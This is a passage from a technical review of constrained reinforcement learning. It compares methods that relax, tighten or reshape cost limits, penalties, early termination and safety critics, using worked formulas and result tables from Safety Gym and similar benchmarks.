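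With PPO-Lagrangian, the fixed schedules succeeded here but failed on the RiverGrid detour, most likely because much of what a Safety Gym agent learns under a loose limit is still useful under a strict one. It has to steer the car or push the box whatever the limit is, and it can reduce its contact with hazards a few steps at a time. On the detour map, by contrast, the agent had to abandon its route and find another.

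### Extra budget for unsafe steps

A schedule loosens the limit for all behaviour at once. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents ESB-CPO, a variant of CPO that adjusts the constraint only for steps the agent takes after using up its limit for the episode. Their example is a robot among obstacles. A robot that tries to avoid collisions from the start settles for a roundabout route, whereas one that ignores them at first finds the direct path and can then learn to avoid the obstacles along it. The example assumes that a good safe route lies close to the risky one.

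CPO estimates how a policy change would affect cost by giving each action a value, then weighting it by how much more or less likely the new policy makes that action. ESB-CPO replaces this value with

V(s′) − V(s) + [α(1 − β) / (1 − α)] × V(s′),

where V(s) is the expected future cost from the current state and V(s′) is the expected future cost from the next one. The first two terms measure whether the step makes the future more or less costly. The last term is the source of the extra budget. While the episode is within its limit, β is 1 and the term vanishes. Once the episode exceeds its limit, β falls towards 0. The factor α starts near 1 and declines during training.

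Suppose an episode has used 1.5 times its limit, which makes β about 0.54 ignoring discounting, and the expected future cost from the next state is 10. The last term is about 42 early in training, when α is 0.9, and about 0.5 later, when α is 0.1. If an update makes this step 10 percent less likely, the estimated cost falls by 4.2 early in training but only 0.05 later, before a scaling factor that applies to every action. The early reduction leaves room under the limit for changes that increase cost elsewhere.

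An update that makes unsafe steps less likely therefore gives the policy extra budget, while one that makes them more likely tightens the constraint. Xu and colleagues argue that the adjustment will usually loosen the constraint, because updates tend to make the policy safer. Their measurements on two tasks support this. The extra budget was much larger than the cost limit early in training and close to zero at the end.

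Their formula for α doesn't quite guarantee that ending. It is

α = tanh(k × e^λ),

where k is a positive setting and λ is a weight that cannot fall below zero. The smallest possible α is therefore tanh(k), which is about 0.1 when k is 0.1. The extra budget disappears completely only when episodes stop exceeding the limit. For a policy that continues to exceed it, some of the adjustment remains.

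Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot walked to a goal, a car pushed a box, a ball rolled to a series of goals and a drone flew in a circle. ESB-CPO earned at least as much return as the best of three constrained baselines. On the drone task, return and cost started high, close to those of an unconstrained algorithm, and cost then fell gradually to the limit. Across the tasks, the final cost was within the limit or very close to it, so there may have been small violations.

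In the task with the four-legged robot, Xu and colleagues set the limit near the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so there was almost nothing to enforce. ESB-CPO came close to the unconstrained agent's performance, while some constrained baselines did much worse. Those baselines evidently lost reward because of how they handled the constraint.

Xu and colleagues also ran the method without the last term on the drone and car tasks. Including the term raised return significantly but also raised cost slightly. The paper gives a designer little help in deciding whether that trade is acceptable, since it presents its results only as curves averaged over "several seeds", an unspecified number of training runs with different random starting conditions.

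### Imitating the safe episodes of a relaxed policy

A policy trained under a loose limit breaks the strict one on average, but it may still produce some episodes that comply. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses those episodes as examples. Its method, SIM, starts from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian under a limit of 28 and aims for a limit of 18.

SIM sorts the policy's episodes into good and bad sets. An episode is good if its cost is at most 18 and its return reaches a threshold, normally the average return of the starting policy. It is bad if its cost is above 18 or its return is well below the current average. A classifier learns to distinguish the actions in bad episodes from those in good episodes and in the policy's latest episodes. The policy then learns to avoid behaviour typical of the bad set. As it improves, it generates new episodes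 for both sets.

This works only if the starting policy's costs vary between episodes. If half of its episodes cost 10 and half cost 46, the average is 28 and SIM has plenty of compliant episodes. If every episode costs exactly 28, it has none. An agent that always wades across three river tiles would likewise produce no compliant episodes under a limit of one. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the starting policy can't easily produce episodes within the limit.

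They also prove a guarantee for an idealized version. If a policy stops producing all the episodes that exceed the limit, and produces the others in their original proportions, its average cost is within the limit. A real policy often can't do this, because the same actions may lead to an episode within the limit one time and over it the next.

On six Safety Gym tasks, with six training runs each, SIM earned the highest reward of the constrained methods while staying within the limit of 18. PPO-Lagrangian generally came second. On the two box-pushing tasks, SIM matched or exceeded the reward of PPO trained without a constraint. This is surprising for a constrained method and suggests that imitating high-return episodes helped with the task itself. Adding SIM to ordinary PPO without a constraint also improved its reward on these tasks.

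Hoang and colleagues say relaxation brought significant advantages, but they report no comparison with a starting policy trained at a limit of 18, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the relaxed start. Such a policy might have produced fewer high-return episodes, as they expect, but it would also have produced more compliant ones.

More practice under the loose limit helped. Hoang and colleagues trained starting policies for 10, 20 and 30 million steps, and on the car's button task these policies earned average returns of 5.3, 8.9 and 14.4. SIM did best when it started from the most experienced policy, but it outperformed PPO-Lagrangian alone even when it started from the least experienced one. That much practice would be risky on a physical robot. In 1,000-step episodes, an agent that used its full allowance of 28 for 30 million steps would incur 840,000 units of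 undiscounted cost, compared with 540,000 at a limit of 18.

In another experiment, SIM started from a policy trained with no limit. It received no cost signal, only a label for whether each episode had broken the limit. It still reached safe policies with competitive rewards on both tasks tested. At least on these tasks, an agent could learn to comply after training that had not discouraged it from touching hazards.

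Results were less reliable when SIM started from random policies. One of six runs on a box-pushing task failed to reach high rewards. Hoang and colleagues corrected this by basing the return threshold on the agent's current performance instead of fixing it in advance. However, this adjustment worked less well than the fixed threshold when the agent could already reach high returns.

### Raising the limit instead

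*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method that instead starts with a limit stricter than the real one and raises it as the agent learns. Simmer also adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. Castellano and colleagues also added this budget for limits that every episode must meet, and Sootla and colleagues found that it helped with limits on average cost too.

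With its default settings, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging on a task that required swinging up a pendulum without passing through an unsafe range of angles. Once it could observe the remaining budget, it kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout. The researchers suggest that the agent benefits from observing at every step how close it is to a violation, rather than relying on the episode's total cost.

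They chose to start strict because they had noticed that agents with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training. Their controller sets the training limit from the gap between a planned budget and the cost the agent actually incurs:

error = planned budget − measured cost

change in limit = K × error + Kᵢ × (sum of recent errors).

For the pendulum, K was 0.01 and Kᵢ was 0.005. If the planned budget is 20 and the measured cost is 30, the error is −10 and the controller lowers the limit by 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the error is −10 again in the next round, the sum of errors is −20 and the limit falls by 0.2. The controller therefore responds more strongly when a violation persists. The full version also smooths the error and prevents the sum from growing too large.

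A second controller learns when to change the limit. It can lower the limit by one level, keep it, or raise it by one level. When the agent's cost is well above its budget, the controller receives a reward of 2 for lowering the limit and −1 for either other choice. When the cost is well below the budget, it receives 2 for raising the limit, 1 for keeping it, and −1 for lowering it. The controller needs a list of possible limits but no timetable for changing them.

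Sootla and colleagues tested both controllers on the pendulum with a limit that every episode had to meet. Both reduced the number of episodes that violated the limit, although neither prevented an initial burst of violations. The first controller did better, but its designer had to supply a sensible plan for the budget. When the limit applied to average cost instead, telling the agent its remaining budget worked so well on the pendulum that the researchers considered the controllers unnecessary.

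For Safety Gym, they used neither controller. They raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and combined this schedule with PID-Lagrangian, the version of PPO-Lagrangian that damps oscillations in cost. The comparison agents used PID-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 throughout. Each figure below averages five runs, with Simmer's result first:

| Task | Return | Final cost | Cost per 100 training steps |
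|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 1.77 / 2.51 |
| Point, button | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 1.83 / 2.56 |
| Point, push | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 1.77 / 2.28 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.78 / 2.55 |
| Car, button | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 1.81 / 2.55 |
| Car, push | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 1.44 / 2.01 |

Simmer reduced the cost rate during training by 22 to 30 percent but didn't make the final policies safer. Their final cost was higher on four of the six tasks, though most differences were small compared with the variation in the results. Return was slightly lower on three tasks, clearly lower on the car's goal task, and higher on the other two.

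The lower limits account for most of the reduction. An agent that used its whole allowance through four equally long stages, with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, would have an average cost of 17.5 per 1,000-step episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps. On five of the six tasks, Simmer's rate was between 1.77 and 1.83, so the agents seem to have used nearly all the cost they were allowed. The reduction in harm is still real, but it is little evidence that the agents learned to explore more carefully.

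Each stage lasted about 10.6 million steps, so the agents reached the final limit only after about 32 million. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer is less efficient because it effectively learns a series of safe policies. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since they used different settings for one part of PID-Lagrangian on three of the six tasks.

Simmer can succeed with the opposite schedule from CLiC because it addresses a different problem. CLiC allows more harm during training to help the agent discover how to do the task. Simmer uses the strictest limit to reduce harm during training. This assumes that the agent can discover how to do the task under that limit. Simmer also avoids teaching habits that later become violations, because any policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 25.

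That assumption would fail on the RiverGrid map where the agent has to cross five river tiles. An agent that started with a limit of two could learn only to stay on the bank, and might remain there after the limit rose. A designer who wants to start with a strict limit therefore needs some reason to believe that a solution exists under that limit and is reasonably easy to find.

### Changing the task and leaving the limit alone

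If a strict limit makes a task too hard to learn, the designer can make the task easier instead of loosening the limit. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cost limit at zero throughout. Its method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), changes where the goal is and how close the agent has to get to it.

One of the environments is a maze in which the agent starts at the bottom left and eventually has to reach goals along the top. A hazardous area lies between the start and the goals, with a safe corridor on the right. CURROT, an earlier curriculum method, considers only reward. As the agent improves, CURROT moves the goals towards the top through the hazardous area, so the agent has to either incur cost or fail. SCG moves them mainly up the safe corridor, so the agent learns to go around the hazardous area.

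SCG does this in three phases. It first favours goals the agent can reach at low cost. When the median cost of the stored successful attempts falls below a threshold, it begins to favour goals that bring high reward. When the median reward of these attempts is also high enough, it moves the goals towards those the agent will finally face, using only goals with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. The cost threshold is slightly looser than the limit of zero. In the maze it is 0.25, the cost of a single step in the hazardous area.

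Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods, two simple safety-aware versions of CURROT and direct training on the final goals. All the methods used PPO-Lagrangian. They ran each method ten times in the maze and five times on each of two other tasks, one in which a car drives to a goal and one in which it pushes a box.

SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest success rate in all three environments. CURROT also ended with zero cost, but it matched SCG's success rate only in the maze, where it accumulated many more violations during training. Direct training had the fewest violations of any method in the maze, but its agents did not reliably learn to reach the goals, much like the strictly trained agents that stayed on the riverbank. Among the methods that learned the task and ended with zero cost, SCG had the fewest violations.

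Koprulu and colleagues measured training harm as the uncancelled total of violations on the goals the agent practised. In the maze, they also estimated the violations the learning policy would have incurred on the final goals. By that measure, SCG took longer than the other methods to stop accumulating violations. The agent was safe during training partly because the curriculum kept it away from goals it couldn't yet reach safely, so stopping training early could leave it unprepared for them.

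On the box-pushing task, agents that skipped the first phase of SCG and started with high-reward goals usually reached the same success rate as agents trained with full SCG, but several ended up with unsafe policies. Agents that skipped the first two phases had the most violations during training and also succeeded less often.

SCG requires a designer who can choose the practice tasks, and at least some of the first ones must be safe. It offers no guarantee on the number of violations. A designer can also write a curriculum by hand, and Koprulu and colleagues cite HASARD, the Doom-based benchmark, as a case where this helped. Both approaches are useful mainly when an easier version of the task teaches the right behaviour. If every route to every goal crosses five river tiles, moving the goal doesn't help an agent with a limit of zero.

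### Looser limits that did not reliably help

Results for relaxation are less favourable in *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano and incur a cost for such things as bending joints too far, colliding or using too much power. The researchers tested how sensitive two algorithms were to the limit, using four hands, a movement from *Pictures at an Exhibition* and a cost for power above a set level.

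They trained agents using CPO and CUP with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CUP first updates the policy to increase reward and then moves it back towards the constraint. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, with three runs per limit. Besides reward and cost, the researchers measured playing accuracy with an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong keys and missed ones.

CPO earned more reward and played more accurately under the two looser limits. CUP showed no consistent pattern, and its average accuracy at the end of training was lowest under the loosest limit. Under the strictest limit, both algorithms ended training with an average cost above 4.32.

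The limit stayed fixed within each run, so these results don't test a curriculum directly. CPO played better at a limit of 43.2 and might still do so if the limit were later cut to 14.4. But the hands might need the extra power to play that well. If so, the strict limit itself lowers the score, and practice under a looser limit would not remove the loss.

CUP's result raises a different doubt, about whether an algorithm will make good use of the freedom a curriculum gives it early in training. An ideal learner would never earn less reward under a looser limit, but CUP did not consistently use the extra freedom well. This evidence is limited, because accuracy is not quite the same as reward and three runs leave a lot of room for chance.

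The results also depended on which quantity was limited. In a broader comparison on six tasks, *OmniPiano* found that CPO and one other algorithm could satisfy limits on joint movement without losing reward or accuracy relative to ordinary PPO, but limits on power reduced both. Relaxing a limit can bring little improvement if the strict limit doesn't hurt performance.

### Comparing the directions

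None of these studies compared a falling limit with a rising limit on the same task with the same algorithm. Such a test could give both schedules the same average limit, so that the agents were allowed the same amount of harm overall and only its timing differed. CLiC's gains and Simmer's lower training cost don't show which direction is better, because they come from different versions of the Safety Gym tasks and Simmer's baseline was a stronger algorithm than CLiC's.

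Each row of the table compares a method with the baselines in its own study:

| Method | Change during training | Harm in training | Harm at the end | Reward or success | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLiC with PPO-Lagrangian | Limit falls | Higher | Within the limit | 10–900% higher | 5 |
| CLiC with CPO | Limit falls | Higher | Over the limit, like plain CPO | 3–80% higher | 5 |
| ESB-CPO | Extra budget shrinks | High at first | Within the limit or close to it | Equal to the best baseline or higher | "Several" |
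| SIM | Limit falls from 28 to 18 after pretraining | Looser limit in pretraining | Within the limit | Highest of the constrained methods | 6 |
| Simmer | Limit rises from 10 to 25 | 22–30% lower | About the same | Mixed | 5 |
| SCG | Tasks get harder, limit stays at zero | Lowest of the methods that learned the task safely | Zero | Highest success rate | 10, 5 and 5 |
| OmniPiano, CPO | None, four fixed limits | Not compared | Over the strictest limit | Higher under the two looser limits | 3 |
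| OmniPiano, CUP | None, four fixed limits | Not compared | Over the strictest limit | No consistent gain from looser limits | 3 |

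## Penalties, shaping and early termination

A designer can alter what the agent learns without changing the cost limit, by modifying the reward or cost signal. Some of these modifications only make learning easier, but others replace the deployment requirement with a different one, often with no sign of this in the training results.

### A penalty as a price

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a long detour or by a shortcut beside lava. The shortcut saves 4 units of reward, but the agent has a 10 percent chance of slipping into the lava on the way. If each fall incurs a penalty of p, the shortcut is better on average by

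4 − 0.1p.

This is positive for any p below 40. At p = 39 the advantage is only 0.1, but a policy that maximizes reward still takes the shortcut every time and falls in once every ten episodes.

The threshold depends on the task as well as the hazard. If the detour gets longer, so that the shortcut saves 8, the threshold rises to 80, and a penalty of 50 no longer prevents falls. A cost limit does not depend on how much reward the shortcut saves. With a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, the agent can take the shortcut in at most half of its episodes.

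A penalty of 10,000 would exceed the threshold for almost any task, but it can stop an unskilled agent from learning. Suppose the goal is worth 50, and the agent stumbles into the lava on 1 percent of attempts even when it takes the detour. An attempt is then worth about 48.5 on average with a penalty of 100, but about −50 with a penalty of 10,000. Standing still earns 0, so with the larger penalty the agent learns to stand still and doesn't get the practice it needs to become more skilled.

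*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) tested lava penalties from 0 to 5 in a small gridworld. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen action a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced policies that ended up in the lava, and large ones slowed learning.

### Guidance that cancels out

Potential-based shaping guides an agent without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

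F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.

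Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. With potential-based shaping, it would have lost the bonus on the other half of the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

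Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates already include the potentials. Shaping therefore cannot correct a badly chosen penalty. A low potential around the lava would warn the agent earlier, but with a penalty of 39 the best policy would still take the shortcut. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

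### Shaping the cost under a limit

Adding potential-based terms to the reward in a constrained problem does not change which policy is best within the cost limit. The terms shift every policy's return by the same constant and leave its cost unchanged.

Adding shaping terms to the cost is riskier, because the agent compares the cost with a fixed limit. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies by cost but shifts every policy's cost by −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. If that potential is 3 and the limit is 5, a policy with a true cost of 8 has a shaped cost of 5 and appears to comply. The designer has unintentionally loosened the limit by 3 and has to lower it to 2 to restore the original requirement. If episodes start in different states, a limit on expected cost needs to shift by the average starting potential, and a per-episode limit by the potential of that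 episode's starting state.

The cancellation also depends on using the same discount for the shaping and the limit. Suppose the designer shapes the cost with γ = 0.99 but compares the undiscounted total with a limit of 25, as Ray and colleagues do in Safety Gym. If the potential stays at 3 for all 1,000 steps, each step adds 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, and the episode's cost appears 30 units lower than it is. A policy with a true cost of 55 would seem to meet the limit exactly.

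Partway through an episode, the shaped total also includes the potential of the current state, so a rule based on this total that ends the episode when the agent's budget runs out would act at the wrong moment. The simplest way to avoid all these problems is to use the shaped cost only to guide the policy, and the original cost to adjust the Lagrangian weight, track the remaining budget and test compliance.

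### How large a penalty has to be

If the constraint is never to fail, a large enough penalty for failure can replace it exactly. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved this for environments without randomness in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). They call a state viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car that can no longer brake before hitting a wall is not in a viable state. With any penalty above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much reward as a safe policy can.

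When time passes in discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_exit − R_stay) / γ − V_min] / γ^T.

T is the longest time the agent can postpone an unavoidable failure, and it must be finite for the theorem to hold. R_doomed is the highest reward per step in nonviable states. R_exit is the highest reward for a step that leads to a nonviable state or to failure, R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that keeps the agent viable, and V_min is the lowest return available from a viable state under the constraint. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work.

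The delay T has the strongest effect, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ = 0.9. A penalty of about 23 is enough if the agent can postpone failure for 10 steps, but the formula gives about 2,150 for 50 steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalizing the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. For the car, that means applying the penalty when it can no longer stop instead of when it hits the wall.

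Their simulated satellite shows how shaping can make a penalty inadequate. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it earned 1 for reaching its target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, regardless of its speed. A satellite that was certain to fail could now collect reward as it passed that distance, and the required penalty rose to 111. A different reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and fuel use, raised the required penalty to 136. Neither reward was potential-based. A designer who adds rewards that seem helpful therefore needs to reconsider the penalty too.

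Penalties cannot replace a limit that allows some failure. In the lava example, the best policy under a limit of 0.05 falls per episode takes the shortcut half the time. With a penalty instead, the best policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 40 and never takes it if the penalty is above 40. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes earns the same return, including mixtures that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues prove this with a similar two-action example. They leave open whether their guarantee carries over to neural networks, where a large penalty can distort the value estimates of safe states as well as unsafe ones.

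Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a penalty for environments with randomness, where even the most careful policy may sometimes fail. They call a policy safe if it makes the chance of failure as small as possible. Their formula for the reward at an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to end an episode among policies that are certain to end it. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely. (The formula only makes sense if this comparison leaves out pairs of equally safe policies, whose difference is zero.) With rewards between −0.1 and 1, D = 50 and C = 1, the reward for touching lava has to be below −55. If two policies' chances of ending safely can differ by as little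 as 0.1, C is 0.1 and the reward has to be below −550.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This can't be true of every task, because if the safe route is also the quickest, the best policy takes it without any penalty. In their own four-state example, a smaller penalty that ignored the diameter still produced safe policies for some levels of randomness. Their formula is better treated as giving a sufficient penalty, like that of Massiani and colleagues. The formula applies only when entering an unsafe state ends the episode and future rewards are not discounted.

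Calculating D and C would require complete knowledge of the environment. The practical algorithm instead sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. This gap starts at zero and grows as the agent learns, so the earliest falls incur almost no penalty. The method therefore includes a relaxed phase without a preset schedule.

In the lava gridworld, the learned penalty balanced safety and speed of learning well over 70 runs. It grew when random slips were more common, which encouraged longer and safer routes. However, the agent started beside the lava, so its failure rate still rose with the slips, and even a policy that is safe by this definition can fall in often.

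Nangue Tasse and colleagues then tested the method in a version of Safety Gym where a collision ends the episode. Over ten runs, their agent failed far less often than agents trained with TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), a Lagrangian version of TRPO, or CPO. Both constrained algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The safer agent also earned less reward, partly because it took longer routes in a task that rewarded every movement towards the goal.

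### Ending the episode at a violation

Instead of choosing a penalty for each violation, the designer can end the episode when the agent exceeds its limit. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in an environment without randomness, the resulting unconstrained problem has the same best policy as the constrained one if the reward for ending early is low enough.

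That condition matters when the agent loses reward at every step. In Sun and colleagues' lava maze, the agent loses 0.1 at each of the 32 steps until it reaches the goal. An agent that can't find the goal could avoid losing about 3 units by stepping into the lava at once. Sun and colleagues prevented this by giving a reward of −10 when an episode in the maze ended early. On their other tasks, making this reward more negative produced more cautious policies, with lower cost and slightly lower reward.

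Ending episodes early saves time on behaviour the agent will never need. Sun and colleagues proved a worst-case advantage of |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1) for hazards the agent cannot leave, where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of hazardous ones. If 60 of 100 states are hazardous, the factor is about 2.4. In simulated walking tasks, their agents learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but not when the simulation continued.

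The drawback is that the agent never finds out what lies beyond a hazard. Sun and colleagues gave the agent a memory network, which summarized its recent experience and helped it apply what it learned in one place to places it had not visited. These are the numbers of successful runs in the lava maze:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
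| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with memory | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The new method also used a different underlying learning algorithm from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from ending episodes early.

Sun and colleagues trained agents on two Safety Gym tasks with a deployment cost limit of 25 or 50, but ended every training episode at the first contact with a hazard. This stricter training gave the best combination of high reward and low cost among the methods they compared. On the car task, it also achieved higher reward and lower cost than a version that let the agent incur cost up to the limit and observe how much of its budget was left. The agent evidently did not need a cost allowance during training to learn these tasks.

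An agent would need the allowance on a map like the RiverGrid crossing. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a ring of hazardous tiles surrounds the agent and its budget covers one crossing. If episodes end at the first contact with a hazard, the agent can never learn what to do outside the ring. It also gets no practice at recovering from a violation, which could matter at deployment because a robot that brushes against an obstacle usually has to carry on.

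### Survival over a random horizon

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a gentler form of termination, related to a technique for training legged robots. Ordinary discounting is mathematically equivalent to an episode that ends at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. In their method, each violation makes an early end more likely. A step with cost c has a survival probability of

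α = exp(−λc),

where λ sets how severe the effect is. The algorithm multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by α. With λ = 0.9, one step in contact with a hazard keeps 41 percent of the reward for that step and everything after it, and three such steps keep 7 percent of later rewards. The simulator does not actually stop, so the agent still experiences what happens after a violation.

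This method solves a constrained problem exactly, but the constraint applies to the probability of surviving until the random end, not to total cost. The two can disagree sharply. Take λ = 0.1 and ignore the random ending:

| Cost per episode | Average cost | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 8% |
| 0 in half of episodes, 50 in the rest | 25 | 50% |
| 0 in half of episodes, 500 in the rest | 250 | 50% |

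Two policies with the same average cost have very different survival, and two with almost identical survival differ tenfold in cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove that cost can grow without bound while survival stays fixed.

Survival determines average cost if the cost accumulated by the time an episode randomly ends follows an exponential distribution. To see where this might hold, Milosevic and colleagues measured the distribution for policies trained without a constraint on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It was closest to exponential on Ant and HalfCheetah, where simulated robots must limit their speed. On CarButton, the distribution had the right shape but about a fifth of the required height.

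They then trained two survival-based algorithms, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, for a million steps with five runs per task. Each cell gives reward and then cost, and the limit was 25:

| Task | MPO, no constraint | CPO | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 / 254 | 1,522 / 20.0 | 829 / 1.3 | 2,779 / 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,654 / 979 | 1,163 / 18.2 | 2,021 / 1.6 | 2,608 / 0.2 |
| PointGoal | 28.0 / 56.5 | 8.2 / 32.8 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
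| CarButton | 26.0 / 250 | −0.8 / 41.0 | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 |

On the two speed tasks, both algorithms stayed far below the limit. On CarButton, both had a higher average cost than unconstrained MPO. No algorithm in the study met the limit on that task, so its difficulty may explain part of the failure. On PointGoal, the distribution test was inconclusive because the unconstrained policy incurred a cost in only 13 percent of episodes. Neither survival-based algorithm met the limit there after a million steps. After 3 million, AS-SAC had a reward of 18.1 and an average cost of 23.3, but the cost varied widely between runs.

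The rewards on these tasks may be part of the problem. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, but a Safety-Gymnasium robot loses reward when it moves away from its goal. Milosevic and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward at every step to compensate. If the total is still negative, a violation benefits the agent by reducing how much reward it loses, much as falling into lava would spare a lost agent further step penalties.

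The algorithms also began with a relaxed phase, in which λ rose from 0 to 0.9 over the first 500,000 steps, so violations had no effect at first. On PointGoal this seems to have helped AS-SAC discover the task. Its reward after a million steps was 25.6 when λ rose gradually, but close to zero when λ was fixed at values from 0.05 to 0.5. The fixed runs ended at a million steps, so more training might have improved their reward. On HalfCheetah, AS-SAC did well with λ fixed at 0.05 or more, and in a simulated human walking task the gradual start made little difference after the early part of training.

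### When the agent overestimates danger

Errors in an agent's own estimates can also alter the cost signal it learns from. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms train a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. If the critic underestimates this cost, the agent takes risks it should avoid, so some methods raise all of the critic's estimates.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this can hide the information the agent needs most, which is how quickly the predicted cost rises or falls as the action changes. The policy improves by following this gradient. If every action looks dangerous, the gradient flattens and the agent can't tell which way to adjust its action. Their own critic raises its cost estimates most where it is uncertain, and twice as strongly if the predicted cost is also above average. It then refines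 its least certain estimates using similar cases that it can predict confidently.

On one task, where a car drives to a goal among hazards, they compared each critic's map of predicted cost with the true one:

| Critic | Gradient error | Error in safe–unsafe contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Uniformly conservative | 1.95 | 0.04 |
| Selective | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The uniformly conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones best, but had by far the worst gradients.

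The effects on the trained agents were less clear. These are average rewards and costs per episode:

| Task and cost limit | Standard | Uniformly conservative | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
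| FetchReach, 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The selective critic had the highest reward of the three critics on four tasks and the lowest cost on three. However, its average cost was within the limit on only two tasks, and on CarButton1 its cost was the highest of the three. Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer violations, but on CarButton1 the comparison is with an agent that ignored cost.

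The table also provides little evidence that overestimating danger reduces reward. The uniformly conservative critic earned more reward than the standard one on four of the six tasks and had a higher cost on four. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. The results better support the conclusion that raising every estimate gives no reliable protection. The refinement step helped, since removing it raised the selective critic's cost on all six tasks.

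### Rewarding a margin below the limit

Many penalty methods act only after a violation, so the agent has no reason to keep its distance from the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a small reward for staying below it. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, their method, IP3O, subtracts κ × P(x) from the objective, where

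P(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and P(x) = a(e^(x/a) − 1) if x < 0.

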